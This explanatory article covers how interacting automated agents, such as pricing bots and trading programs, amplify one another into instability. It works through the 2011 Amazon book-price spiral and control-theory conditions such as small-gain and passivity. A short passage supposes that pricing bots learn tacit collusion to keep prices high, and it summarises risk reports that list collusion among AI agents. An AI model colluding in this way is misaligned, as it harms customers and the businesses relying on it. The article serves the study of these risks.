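# When interacting AI agents amplify each other into instability

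## How can automated agents that work as designed drive one another out of control?

An automated agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. It may follow a fixed rule, learn from experience or run on a large language model. Such agents set prices, trade securities and hand work to one another, so the output of one often becomes the input of the next. When these links form a loop, a small change can grow as it travels around, and the agents' behavior can escalate or swing back and forth even though none of them is faulty. Control theory, the mathematics of systems that react to their own effects, has two families of conditions that rule this out. Small-gain conditions limit how strongly each agent reacts, and passivity conditions limit the direction and timing of its reactions.

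### Two booksellers on Amazon

In spring 2011 a researcher at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Michael Eisen, the head of the researcher's laboratory, then tracked the prices of the two new copies each day and worked out how the sellers' software set them. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

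Each rule makes commercial sense. The first keeps profnath's price just below the next lowest. Eisen could only guess at the reason for the second. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy, counted on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying profnath's copy if an order came in. GOOD's *What do you call a thriving marketplace of robots buying nonexistent books* describes similar listings, in which reseller bots offer "Like New" used copies of a title that the publisher prints only on demand. In all likelihood, nobody owned those copies.

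The product of the two factors is 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by about 27 percent. This fits the prices Eisen saw. He recorded bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57 early on, and eight more rounds at 1.268 bring it to $23.7 million, where it peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same two rules, it would take about 51 rounds, or some seven weeks at one round a day, for the price to climb from $134.97 back to $23.7 million.

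The reset left the same rules, or similar ones, in place. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April. The price was climbing again, though more slowly than before, since four full rounds from $134.97 would have brought it to about $349.

### Loop gain

The booksellers formed a feedback loop, a closed path of influence by which an agent's action comes back to it through the reactions of others. An agent's gain is an upper bound on the ratio of the change in its output to the change in input that caused it. For a rule that only multiplies, the gain is the multiplier, so profnath's gain was 0.9983 and bordeebook's was 1.270589. The loop gain, here the product of the two, is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop. Instability means that a small disturbance grows without limit, grows until something outside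 the loop stops it, or turns into lasting oscillation. On Amazon, a person at profnath presumably looked at the price and stopped the growth.

Someone testing either program alone would have found it doing what its owner wanted, and could not have spotted the problem from its gain. If the rival had charged less than 78.7 percent of bordeebook's price, bordeebook's rule could not have produced a spiral, since 0.787 × 1.270589 is almost exactly 1. With many agents and overlapping loops, checking a single product of gains is no longer enough, and the small-gain theorem instead provides a test on a whole table of gains.

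How much a loop magnifies a disturbance follows from a geometric series. Suppose that something pushes one agent's output up by 1 and keeps it up, as when a supplier raises a seller's costs by a dollar for good. The push travels round the loop and returns as an extra k, where k is the loop gain. That extra k travels round in turn and returns as k², and so on. The total effect is

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

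Everything after the first term is k times the whole series, so the sum S satisfies S = 1 + kS, which gives S = 1/(1 − k). This works only if the series has a finite sum. The first n terms add up to (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k), and for k between 0 and 1 this approaches 1/(1 − k) because kⁿ shrinks towards zero. At k = 1 every trip adds another 1, and above 1 every trip adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit.

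| Loop gain k | Final effect of a lasting push of 1 | Trips needed to reach 95 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 58 |
| 1 or more | no limit | – |

A loop with a gain of 0.95 is technically stable, but over dozens of rounds it turns a one-dollar change into a twenty-dollar one. Someone who watched only the first ten rounds could easily mistake it for a runaway loop. The total effect is also very sensitive to changes in gain near 1. Raising the gain from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the multiplier from 20 to 100, so anyone using loop gain as a safety margin needs to know it precisely when it is close to 1.

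### Where a stable loop comes to rest

If the booksellers' loop gain had been below 1, their prices would have fallen toward zero, because each bot multiplied the other's price by a fixed number. Two bots that each price 1 percent below the other have a loop gain of 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, which halves a $20 price in about 35 rounds and brings it to one cent in fewer than 380. The print-on-demand book in GOOD shows a milder case of this downward pull. One bot priced its copy at $55, but two others priced theirs at $14.94 and $12.50, below the retail price, and those sellers could profit only by overcharging for shipping.

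The rules lack a fixed term, such as the seller's own cost. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce*, by the operations researcher Dana Popescu, recommends a pair of rules that includes one. The seller with the weaker ratings prices a set percentage below its competitor, while the better-rated seller charges a fixed sum plus a percentage of the competitor's price. In Popescu's modelling, simple rules like these, with well-estimated parameters, helped the market reach equilibrium.

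For example, suppose the first seller charges 99 percent of the second's price, and the second charges $8 plus 50 percent of the first's. The loop gain is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and the second seller's price settles at 8/(1 − 0.495), or $15.84, from any starting point. This is the formula for S with a push of 8 instead of 1. But adding a fixed amount does not stabilize a loop whose gain is above 1. If bordeebook had added $8 to its 127 percent, the price would have risen slightly faster.

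If the second seller's percentage rises from 50 to 90, the loop gain becomes 0.891, which is still below 1, and the price settles at about $73 for a book that cost $8. Stability guarantees only that prices settle and that disturbances fade. Whether the settled price is a good one depends on the fixed terms and on what buyers are willing to pay.

Popescu blames the 2011 spiral on the absence of price bounds, and Eisen blames the lack of a built-in sanity check. Both are right that a ceiling would have limited the damage, but it would not have removed the feedback loop. With the same two rules, the price would have climbed to the ceiling and stayed there.

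### Opposing feedback and oscillation

So far, every change has led to further change in the same direction, as when a higher price led to a still higher one. This is reinforcing feedback. In opposing feedback, the reaction works against the change, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a warm room. Opposing feedback usually steadies a system, but it can also destabilize it if the agents correct too much or too late.

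Suppose a product should cost $100 but is priced at $110. Each round, an agent removes a share c of the gap, leaving 1 − c times the old gap. With c = 1, the agent corrects the price in one step. If a second, identical agent acts in the same market and neither accounts for the other, their combined share is 2 and the price falls to $90. In the next round, both correct upwards and the price returns to $110. With a third such agent, the combined share is 3 and the swings double every round.

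| Who corrects, and on what information | Gap from the right price, round by round ($) |
|---|---|
| One agent, up-to-date | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Two agents, up-to-date | 10, −10, 10, −10, 10, −10, 10 |
| Three agents, up-to-date | 10, −20, 40, −80, 160, −320, 640 |
| One agent, one round late | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 |
| One agent correcting by half, one round late | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 |

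The fourth row has the same faultless agent as the first, but it acts on the previous round's gap. It keeps selling after the price is already right, then keeps buying after the price has recovered, and the cycle never ends. Halving the reaction, as in the last row, lets the swings die out. In this model, if agents have current information, the price settles as long as the share of the gap they together remove each round is below 2. That limit falls to 1 when their information is one round old and to about 0.62 when it is two rounds old. The older the information, the weaker the combined reaction must be, which is why control theory has conditions on both strength and timing.

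When feedback opposes the original push, k is negative. The formula 1/(1 − k) still holds as long as k lies between −1 and 1, so at k = −0.5 a lasting push of 1 ends up as only about 0.67.

### Two mechanisms that look similar

Agents can also fail together because they share a flaw, even without a feedback loop between them. The underlying condition is usually called monoculture, in which many agents rely on the same model, data or rule and so react alike. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021, showing that a scoring rule that looks best to each decision-maker can leave everyone worse off once all adopt it, because their mistakes then coincide.

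Buying models from different providers helps less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how much the models' flaws overlap, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Even forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning could plausibly lead the models to make similar mistakes.

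The two mechanisms can be hard to tell apart from the outside. On the evening of 12 December 2014, the prices of goods from many independent sellers on Amazon's British site dropped to as little as a penny. All the sellers used the same repricing tool, RepricerExpress, and some lost up to $30,000. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the collapse to a "self-reinforcing loop", and INSEAD Knowledge attributes it to a rule that kept pricing items slightly below the competition. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) instead reports that between seven and eight o'clock the tool made its customers' goods available at minimum prices, which sounds like a single defect affecting every seller at once. A record of successive prices would settle the question, because a loop lowers prices in repeated steps with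 a steady ratio between them, like the steps Eisen found, while a shared defect produces a single drop.

The distinction matters for the remedy because making agents react less strongly calms a loop but doesn't fix a bug they all share. The two problems can also compound, as the table of gaps shows. Identical agents respond to the same signal at the same moment, so their corrections add up, and a reaction that is harmless from one agent becomes excessive when three agents have it at once.

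The other problem that can look like runaway instability is a group of agents settling on a harmful outcome. For instance, pricing bots can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. This outcome may be stable, which is bad for customers because prices stay high.

### How two recent risk reports classify these dynamics

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, keep the three mechanisms apart. They list three ways in which groups of AI agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that can lead there, largely whatever the agents' incentives. "Destabilising dynamics" is one of the seven, and correlated failure among similar agents comes under another, "network effects". The report divides destabilising dynamics into five kinds:

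- feedback loops, which can amplify or dampen;
- cycles, in which agents that learn from one another never settle;
- chaos, where tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different paths;
- phase transitions, where a small change in conditions abruptly alters the behaviour of the whole;
- distributional shift, where other agents' adaptation takes a system outside the conditions it trained for.

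The best-known feedback loop that Hammond and colleagues cite is the 2010 flash crash in American shares, and they think speed sets such crashes apart. Loop gain measures growth per trip around the loop, and the booksellers took about a day for each trip. At one trip per second, 51 trips would take less than a minute, ending well before anyone at profnath could have looked. Hammond and colleagues also concede that research on these dynamics has mostly used small abstract games and simple learning algorithms, and that as of early 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems.

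In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a December study from the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) borrow a typology of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that a whole system shows but its individual parts do not. They expect a system to be stable when reinforcing and inhibiting feedback balance (type IIa) and unstable when only one of them is present (type IIb). Type III involves many interlocking feedbacks. From the literature and two invented scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a welfare office, they identify 17 risks in seven categories. Herding, in which trading agents copy one another's purchases, is one of the "limit risks", where a system converges on a bad course. The "complexification risks" include chaotic behaviour and the possibility that individually safe agents form an unsafe system.

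The rule about signs does not always hold, because stability also depends on the size of the reaction. A purely reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.5 settles after a few rounds, and a purely opposing loop is stable as long as its corrections are moderate and prompt. Darius and colleagues also classify both herding and tacit collusion as the unstable type IIb, although in their own account of collusion the bidding algorithms push energy prices up to a near-monopoly level and the prices then stay there.

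## What does the small-gain theorem guarantee?

The small-gain theorem guarantees that every signal in a feedback loop stays bounded if the loop gain is below 1. Limiting how strongly agents react can therefore be enough by itself to keep a feedback loop stable. The control theorist George Zames, who wanted to judge a feedback loop from rough facts about its parts, proved the theorem in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966). Earlier methods grew out of H. S. Black's 1927 feedback amplifier and dealt with linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011, in the handbook chapter *Input–Output Stability*). Zames's theorem also covers nonlinear systems.

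### Two systems in a loop

Let e stand for everything that reaches an agent over time and y for everything it puts out, both as deviations from a baseline such as the usual price. Write ‖e‖ for the size of a whole signal, which could be the largest value it ever takes or the square root of the sum of its squares. An agent has gain g if there is a fixed number b such that, for every possible input,

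‖y‖ ≤ g‖e‖ + b.

The constant b covers whatever the agent does unprompted, such as rounding its prices or adding random noise.

Now connect two agents. Each receives the other's output plus some disturbance u from outside, so e₁ = u₁ + y₂ and e₂ = u₂ + y₁. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, which gives two inequalities:

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + g₂‖e₂‖ + b₂

‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖u₂‖ + g₁‖e₁‖ + b₁

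Putting the second into the first and moving the ‖e₁‖ terms to the left leaves

(1 − g₁g₂)‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + b₂ + g₂(‖u₂‖ + b₁).

If g₁g₂ is below 1, the factor 1 − g₁g₂ on the left is positive, and dividing by it gives an upper bound on ‖e₁‖ that depends only on the disturbances and the constants. Swapping the labels gives the bound on ‖e₂‖, which completes the proof. The factor 1/(1 − g₁g₂) is the sum of the geometric series 1 + g₁g₂ + (g₁g₂)² + …, where g₁g₂ is the loop gain.

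Moving ‖e₁‖ to the left is valid only if ‖e₁‖ is finite, which is what the proof is meant to establish. Applying the argument to the record up to some time T, when everything is still finite, avoids this circularity. The resulting ceiling does not depend on T, so it holds for all time. The loop must also have a solution. Teel and colleagues give the example of two systems that copy their input instantly, whose equations have no solution unless the two disturbances cancel exactly. Agents that take any time to react avoid this problem.

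One of the agents can amplify its input as long as the loop gain stays below 1. With g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 0.4, the loop gain is 0.8, and a disturbance of 1 at the first agent's input produces a signal there of at most 5. The loop also amplifies the constants. If each agent jitters by up to one cent, the first agent's input can wander by up to (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01)/0.2 = 0.07, or seven cents, even with no outside disturbance.

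### What the proof does not use

The theorem doesn't assume that the agents are linear, that their behavior stays the same over time, or that anyone knows how they work inside. It applies to a lookup table, a neural network or a human clerk, as long as someone can vouch for the bound. Because it assumes so little, it is widely used. *Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (2021), for instance, derives most of its results about optimization algorithms from it.

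The proof does not depend on the length of any delay either. A delay shifts a signal in time without changing its size, so its gain is 1, and adding one anywhere in the loop does not change the product of the gains. If size means the largest value, this holds even when delays vary from one message to the next. A loop with a gain of 0.5 cuts a disturbance to about a thousandth of its size in ten trips, whether each trip takes a millisecond or a day.

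The small-gain theorem guarantees boundedness but not convergence. Suppose a bot charges $12 when its rival charges $11 or less and $10 otherwise, and the rival matches the bot's price. The prices alternate between $12 and $10 forever. The bot's price is never more than $1 from $11, so its gain is 0 with a constant b of 1. The loop gain is therefore also 0, and the small-gain condition holds with the widest possible margin. Agents that choose among a few discrete actions are often of this kind, and for them most of the useful information is in b.

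### Incremental gain and contraction

Ruling out such cycles takes a stricter definition, which compares two possible histories. An agent has incremental gain g if, for any two inputs e and e′, the outputs satisfy

‖y − y′‖ ≤ g‖e − e′‖.

Without the constant, the two-price bot now fails badly, because a one-cent difference in the rival's price around $11 changes the bot's price by $2, which is 200 times as much.

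When the product of the incremental gains is below 1, one trip round the loop is a contraction: it brings any two starting points closer together. If the agents take turns and each reacts only to the other's latest move, the loop then settles. A trip multiplies distances by at most some k below 1, so each trip moves the agents at most k times as far as the one before, and the total distance they move is finite. The loop has only one resting point, because a trip would bring two resting points closer together, but by definition it leaves each where it is. This is why the booksellers would have had a single resting price under Popescu's rules.

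Zames's paper also contains parallel theorems for continuity instead of boundedness. Continuity here means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Bin and Angeli (2025) note in *On an Abstraction of Lyapunov and Lagrange Stability* that Zames's definition of stability required both properties.

### Gains that vary with the size of the signal

A single number describes many agents poorly. A trading program might ignore small price moves, react strongly to middling ones and hit a position limit on large ones. Input-to-state stability, a concept that Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, replaces the number with a function. Kawan (2025), in *The Small-Gain Condition for Infinite Networks Modeled on ℓ^∞-Spaces*, explains the original motive: a controller that steadies a system on paper may fail once its real implementation departs slightly from the design. A system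 with internal state x is input-to-state stable if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖),

where u is the input, here measured by its largest value. The term β is what remains of the starting position and fades to zero with time. The function γ is the gain. It is zero at zero and rises with the size of the input, along any curve.

For two such systems in a loop, the product of gains becomes a composition. After one trip around the loop, a signal of size s has size at most γ₁(γ₂(s)). This bound must be smaller than s for every s above zero, which means the composition must stay below the identity function.

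Teel and colleagues analyze a loop of two subsystems, one of which has no finite gain. The first subsystem's response rises in proportion to its input until the input reaches 1, then stays at a ceiling c. The second's response to an input s grows exponentially, as ε(eˢ − 1), so no single number can serve as its gain. The loop is stable if ε is below 1/(eᶜ − 1), which is 0.58 for a ceiling of 1 and only 0.05 for a ceiling of 3. A cap on one agent's response can therefore keep a loop stable even when the other agent's response grows exponentially, but the largest ε this allows falls quickly as the cap rises.

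When each system's bound adds up the effects of its inputs, the theorem requires the loop gain to stay below the identity by a margin that grows with the signal. Zhong-Ping Jiang, Andrew Teel and Laurent Praly included this condition when they proved the theorem for input-to-state stability in 1994. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) shows by example why it cannot be dropped. Each of the two systems in the example has the gain s(1 − e⁻ˢ), which is below s for every positive s, so the composition is too. But the gap between the gain and s, as a share of s, shrinks to zero as s grows. Under the paper's equations, a constant input of 0.4 to both systems makes their states grow from zero without limit. With constant gains, any loop gain below 1 provides the required margin, since a loop gain of 0.99, for example, takes 1 percent off a signal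 of any size.

The margin matters for agents that have been tested only under ordinary conditions. A reaction that seems safely damped for small moves may not be damped for large ones, and the guarantee covers every disturbance only if the condition holds at every size. Hilborne and Lanzon (2022) offer a more limited alternative, a local small-gain condition that guarantees stability only for inputs up to a stated size. For example, suppose each round of a loop turns a deviation x into 0.1x² plus a new disturbance. If no disturbance exceeds 2.5, a deviation that starts at zero never exceeds 5. With a steady disturbance of 2.6, it grows without bound.

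### Many agents and the gain matrix

With more than two agents, the bookkeeping goes into a gain matrix Γ, a table whose entry in row i, column j bounds how strongly agent j's output moves agent i's. Let s be the list of signal sizes, one per agent, and d the list of outside disturbances. The two inequalities of the proof become one inequality between lists, s ≤ Γs + d, and the solution has the same form as before:

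s ≤ (I + Γ + Γ² + Γ³ + …)d

Here I is the identity matrix, Γ² contains the influences that travel over two links, and Γ³ contains those that travel over three. The series has a finite sum exactly when the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. For a gain matrix, the spectral radius is the long-run growth factor per round. Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that if each system is input-to-state stable with constant gains and the spectral radius is below 1, the whole network is input-to-state stable. For two agents, the spectral radius is √(g₁g₂), the growth per link rather than per round trip, so the matrix condition reduces to Zames's.

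The more of its own state an agent retains from one step to the next, the larger its entries. *Small-gain analysis of exponential incremental input/output-to-state stability* (Gatke, Schiller and Müller, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for comparing two histories of a network. This version divides each link's one-step strength by 1 − η, where η is the share of a deviation that the receiving subsystem carries over to the next step. For example, an agent that takes up 5 percent of a neighbor's signal per step but retains 90 percent of its own state has an entry of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

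Consider three agents with these gains:

| | from agent 1 | from agent 2 | from agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to agent 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| to agent 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| to agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.9, so the spectral radius is exactly 0.9. If all three agents deviate by 1, each deviates by at most 0.9 one round later. A lasting push of 1 on every agent eventually makes each deviate by at most 10. The same push on agent 1 alone eventually makes agent 1 deviate by at most 3.7, agent 2 by at most 3.1 and agent 3 by at most 2.9.

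Now let agent 2 react twice as strongly to agent 3, with 0.6 in place of 0.3. The network contains five loops, and each still looks comfortable:

| Loop | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 0.788 | 1.028 |

No loop has a gain above 0.42, but the spectral radius has risen to about 1.01. If the agents start at deviations of 1, 1.20 and 1.03, and every reaction is as strong as its bound allows and pushes the same way, the deviations grow to 1.012, 1.218 and 1.04 in the next round. At this rate they double in about 56 rounds, so the growth would be easy to miss in a short trial.

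With three agents, the spectral radius is below 1 exactly when the five loop gains add up to less than 1. In larger networks, a sum below 1 still guarantees stability, but some networks with a larger sum are also stable because loops that share no agent do not reinforce each other. The three-agent network here tips into instability when agent 2's reaction reaches 0.565. At 0.5, agent 2's row already adds up to 1.1, but the network is stable because the other two agents react weakly enough to compensate. An owner therefore cannot tell from an agent's own row alone whether it is safe.

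Kawan describes the general condition, which also covers gains that are functions, as "no joint increase". It requires that, for any pattern of deviations, at least one agent's deviation shrinks in the next round. The pattern of 1, 1.20 and 1.03 violates this condition, but no pattern does so in the original network.

### When checking each loop is enough

The example assumes that influences add, so agent 2 responds to the sum of the influences from agents 1 and 3. Some agents respond only to the largest influence, such as a pricing bot that undercuts its cheapest rival. The bot's price changes by at most its own multiplier times the largest change among its rivals' prices, however many rivals there are.

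If all agents combine influences by taking the maximum, checking that each loop shrinks the signal is enough to guarantee stability, as Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2009) set out in *Small gain theorems for large scale systems and construction of ISS Lyapunov*. In that case, one can trace any deviation back along a single path of influence. A path longer than the number of agents must revisit some of them, so it consists mostly of complete loops, each of which shrinks the signal. When influences add, a deviation is the sum over all the paths that lead to it. The number of paths can grow faster than the signal along each one shrinks, as happened in the three-agent network. Influences also add among trading agents that meet the sum of everyone's orders, so a regulator or platform that checks their loops one at a time could approve a network that becomes unstable.

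A network with no loops passes either test. Dashkovskiy and colleagues show in their 2005 paper that a one-way chain of input-to-state stable systems is itself input-to-state stable, however long it is. The gain matrix of such a chain has a spectral radius of zero. But twenty agents in a row, each with a gain of 1.2, can turn a deviation of 1 into one of 38 by the end. The deviation doesn't grow without limit, because the signal leaves the chain, but the output may still be useless. Kawan warns that measures of stability may worsen as a network grows, even while input-to-state stability holds.

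### How the limit shrinks as agents multiply

Suppose n agents all push one another in the same direction, and each affects every other with gain g. Every row of the gain matrix sums to (n − 1)g, which is also the spectral radius, so the small-gain condition is (n − 1)g < 1. With 10,000 agents, g must be below about 0.0001 to meet it.

Ecologists met the same question with species in place of agents. In 1972 Robert May considered n species in which any two interact with probability C, called the connectance, and the strengths of interaction scatter randomly around zero with standard deviation σ. If each species alone returns to rest at a standard rate of 1, a large community is almost certainly stable when

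σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when σ√(nC) is above 1. The square root comes from cancellation. Adding up n pushes of the same sign gives a total proportional to n, while pushes of random sign mostly offset one another and leave a total proportional to √n. For agents that act in rounds, σ√(nC) is approximately the spectral radius of the table of signed influences, so the same threshold applies.

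| Largest safe reaction of each of 10,000 agents to another | All react to all | Each reacts to 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| All push the same way | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Signs are random | 0.01 | 0.1 |

For the loop to stay stable in the fully connected case, agents that react alike must react a hundred times more weakly than agents whose reactions point in random directions, because identical reactions don't cancel each other out.

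Nearly random reactions do not help much either. Suppose the reactions of 10,000 agents have a standard deviation of 0.005, half of May's limit, but their average is 0.0001 instead of zero. That average is only one-fiftieth of the standard deviation, but because all the agents share it, it contributes 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which is enough to put the network at the edge of instability.

Adding agents does not always destabilize a system. If each agent reacts to the average of the others with a total sensitivity of 0.8, its reaction to any single one shrinks as the population grows, and the spectral radius stays at 0.8 for any n. The effect of a newcomer depends on whether it adds to the total reaction or takes a share of it. A trader who brings newly borrowed money to a market adds to it, while one who takes over another trader's customers may not.

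May's criterion is also probabilistic, and it describes small deviations around one resting point. It doesn't guarantee stability when agents' reactions become aligned because they learn from the same data or copy whoever did well recently. The small-gain condition does, because it allows for the worst combination of signs, so its limit is 0.0001 even when the signs are random.

### How much the condition gives away

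The main objection to the small-gain condition is that it is too strict. It is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a rule based on it could ban combinations of agents that would have worked well.

The small-gain condition can miss most of the range in which a loop is stable. Suppose a slow agent moves a tenth of the way towards its target each round, and a second agent sets that target at −K times the slow agent's current position. If the position is x, the next position is (0.9 − 0.1K)x, so for positive K the loop settles whenever K is below 19, and K = 9 brings it to rest in one round. The slow agent's gain is 1, because it eventually reaches any fixed target, so the loop gain is K and the small-gain condition holds only for K below 1. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee stability for values from 1 up to 19, including K = 9, which settles fastest.

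With the sign reversed, the second agent sets the target at +K times the position, and the next position is (0.9 + 0.1K)x. The position then grows without bound for any K above 1, so the small-gain limit is exact for this loop. Someone who knows only that the second agent's gain is K cannot tell which of the two loops they have.

*The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) considers a linear system that doesn't change over time, connected to a partner known only to have a gain of at most α. It shows that a single bound on the closed loop's gain covers every such partner if and only if the first system's gain is below 1/α. A NASA workshop lecture, *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), teaches the same point with a proof that constructs a destabilizing partner, which engineers can try out in simulation. The condition may therefore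 be stricter than a particular pair of systems needs, but it can't be relaxed when only a gain limit is known. Two firms that tell each other only an upper bound on their agents' gain would need further information about the agents to justify a looser condition.

The simplest kind of extra information is an approximate description of how one agent reacts. Teel and colleagues describe a loop transformation that moves the known part of the reaction into the other half of the loop and applies the small-gain theorem to the remainder. In their example, one component is unstable by itself, so it has no finite gain and the original theorem cannot apply. The transformation shows that the loop is stable as long as the reaction opposes the signal with a strength between 0.214 and 0.372, so it is enough to know the reaction to within about 27 percent of the middle of that range.

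A related rewriting works for the price-correcting agents, who together remove a share c of the price gap each round. A price accumulates corrections, so a steady push moves it forever and it has no finite gain either. With information one round old, the gap x follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − c·xₜ₋₁.

The old gap differs from the current one only by the latest correction, so xₜ₋₁ = xₜ + c·xₜ₋₂. Substituting gives

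xₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)xₜ − c²·xₜ₋₂.

The sizes of the two weights are 1 − c and c², and for c between 0 and 1 they add up to less than 1. The gap must shrink, whatever the signs. The same steps work for longer delays:

| Age of the information | True limit on c | Limit proved by small gain after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 2 | 2 |
| 1 round | 1 | 1 |
| 2 rounds | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 10 rounds | 0.15 | 0.10 |

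The rewritten test is exact at short delays and about a third too strict at long ones, which is acceptable for such a short calculation. It requires knowing that the agents correct the gap and how old their information is, neither of which a gain bound includes.

Gatke and colleagues give a second form of their condition, which measures each subsystem with an energy-like function instead of the distance between histories. Their analysis indicates that this form is less conservative. Owners can check it one subsystem at a time, and if a network contains only a few types of subsystem, adding more copies does not make the check harder.

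Taking timing into account can confirm stability for still more values of K. *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) builds on a test that checks each frequency, or speed of oscillation, separately. At every frequency, either the product of the gains must be below 1 or the combined shift in timing must stay short of half a cycle, the point at which opposing feedback becomes reinforcing. For the slow agent, the shift reaches half a cycle only for a signal that flips every round, and the agent passes on one-nineteenth of such a signal. The same reasoning therefore covers every K below 19, the entire stable range.

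This has been difficult to extend beyond two systems. Gain bounds multiply along any chain, but the corresponding timing bounds do not. Ponomarev introduces additional quantities that make the timing bounds combine through nested series, parallel and feedback connections. In one example, the method proves stability precisely because the gain is high. All of this applies to linear systems whose response does not change over time. A fixed pricing formula may fit that description near its usual operating point, but an agent that keeps learning does not, because its response to the same signal changes.

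## When can agents that react strongly or keep learning still settle?

Agents that react strongly can still settle if their reactions push against a disturbance and arrive in time. Passivity, the second family of stability conditions, formalizes this idea. It doesn't limit how strong a reaction can be, so it covers many loops that the small-gain condition doesn't. It also applies to agents that keep learning.

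### Stored energy

A system is passive if it can never give out more energy than it has received and stored. Jan Willems built a general theory on this idea in 1972. In a circuit, power is voltage times current, and in a machine it is force times velocity. For any other system with an input u and an output y, the product of the two plays the part of power. The system is passive if some function V of its internal state, which is never negative, satisfies

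V(T) − V(0) ≤ ∫ u(t)·y(t) dt

over any period from 0 to T. V is the stored "energy", and it need not be physical. For example, let the input be the flow of buy orders into a market and the output be x, the price's distance from its fair level. If each order moves the price by one dollar, V = x²/2 works, because it changes at a rate of exactly x times the order flow. A price of this kind is lossless: it stores everything it receives.

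Now connect two passive systems in opposing feedback, so that the first receives an outside disturbance e minus the second's output, and the second receives the first's output. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, give a short proof that this loop is stable, provided that the first system also loses some energy along the way. Precisely, for some positive number ρ it must satisfy

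V(T) − V(0) ≤ ∫ (u·y − ρy²) dt.

Suppose neither system has any energy stored at the start. Adding up the energy that flows into both, the exchange between them cancels, because what one gives the other receives. Only the energy from the disturbance remains, and it has to cover the loss:

ρ‖y₁‖² ≤ ∫ e·y₁ dt ≤ ‖e‖·‖y₁‖.

Dividing by ‖y₁‖ gives ‖y₁‖ ≤ ‖e‖/ρ, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the integral of the squared signal. The bound does not depend on the second system's gain, so it holds even if that system amplifies its input a thousandfold.

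The loss is essential. Two lossless systems that each accumulate their input, connected in opposing feedback, behave like a weight on a frictionless spring. They pass the same energy back and forth forever, and a small push repeated in time with the oscillation makes it grow without limit.

Khong and van der Schaft also prove a converse: a system that is stable with every passive partner must itself be strictly passive, meaning that it loses energy in proportion to both its input and its output. Their motivation comes from robotics, where designers know little about the objects a robot will touch, except that most of them cannot generate energy. As with the small-gain theorem, the condition cannot be relaxed without knowing more about the partner. The choice between the two theorems therefore depends on whether one knows how strongly the partner reacts or in which direction.

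### Ten value traders and five momentum traders

Suppose a market has two kinds of trader. Value traders sell when the price is above its fair level and buy when it is below. Momentum traders do the opposite, because they expect a high price to go higher. A trader of strength 0.3 trades 0.3 units a minute for each dollar of mispricing, and each unit traded moves the price by one dollar.

Ten value traders of strength 0.3 pull the price back with a total strength of 3, while five momentum traders of strength 0.5 push it away with a total strength of 2.5. The net pull is 0.5, so a mispricing halves about every 1.4 minutes. If two more momentum traders arrive, the push rises to 3.5 and any mispricing doubles every 1.4 minutes, so a $1 error grows to $148 in ten minutes. If two value traders leave instead, mispricings also grow, because the remaining pull of 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 is less than the push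 of 2.5.

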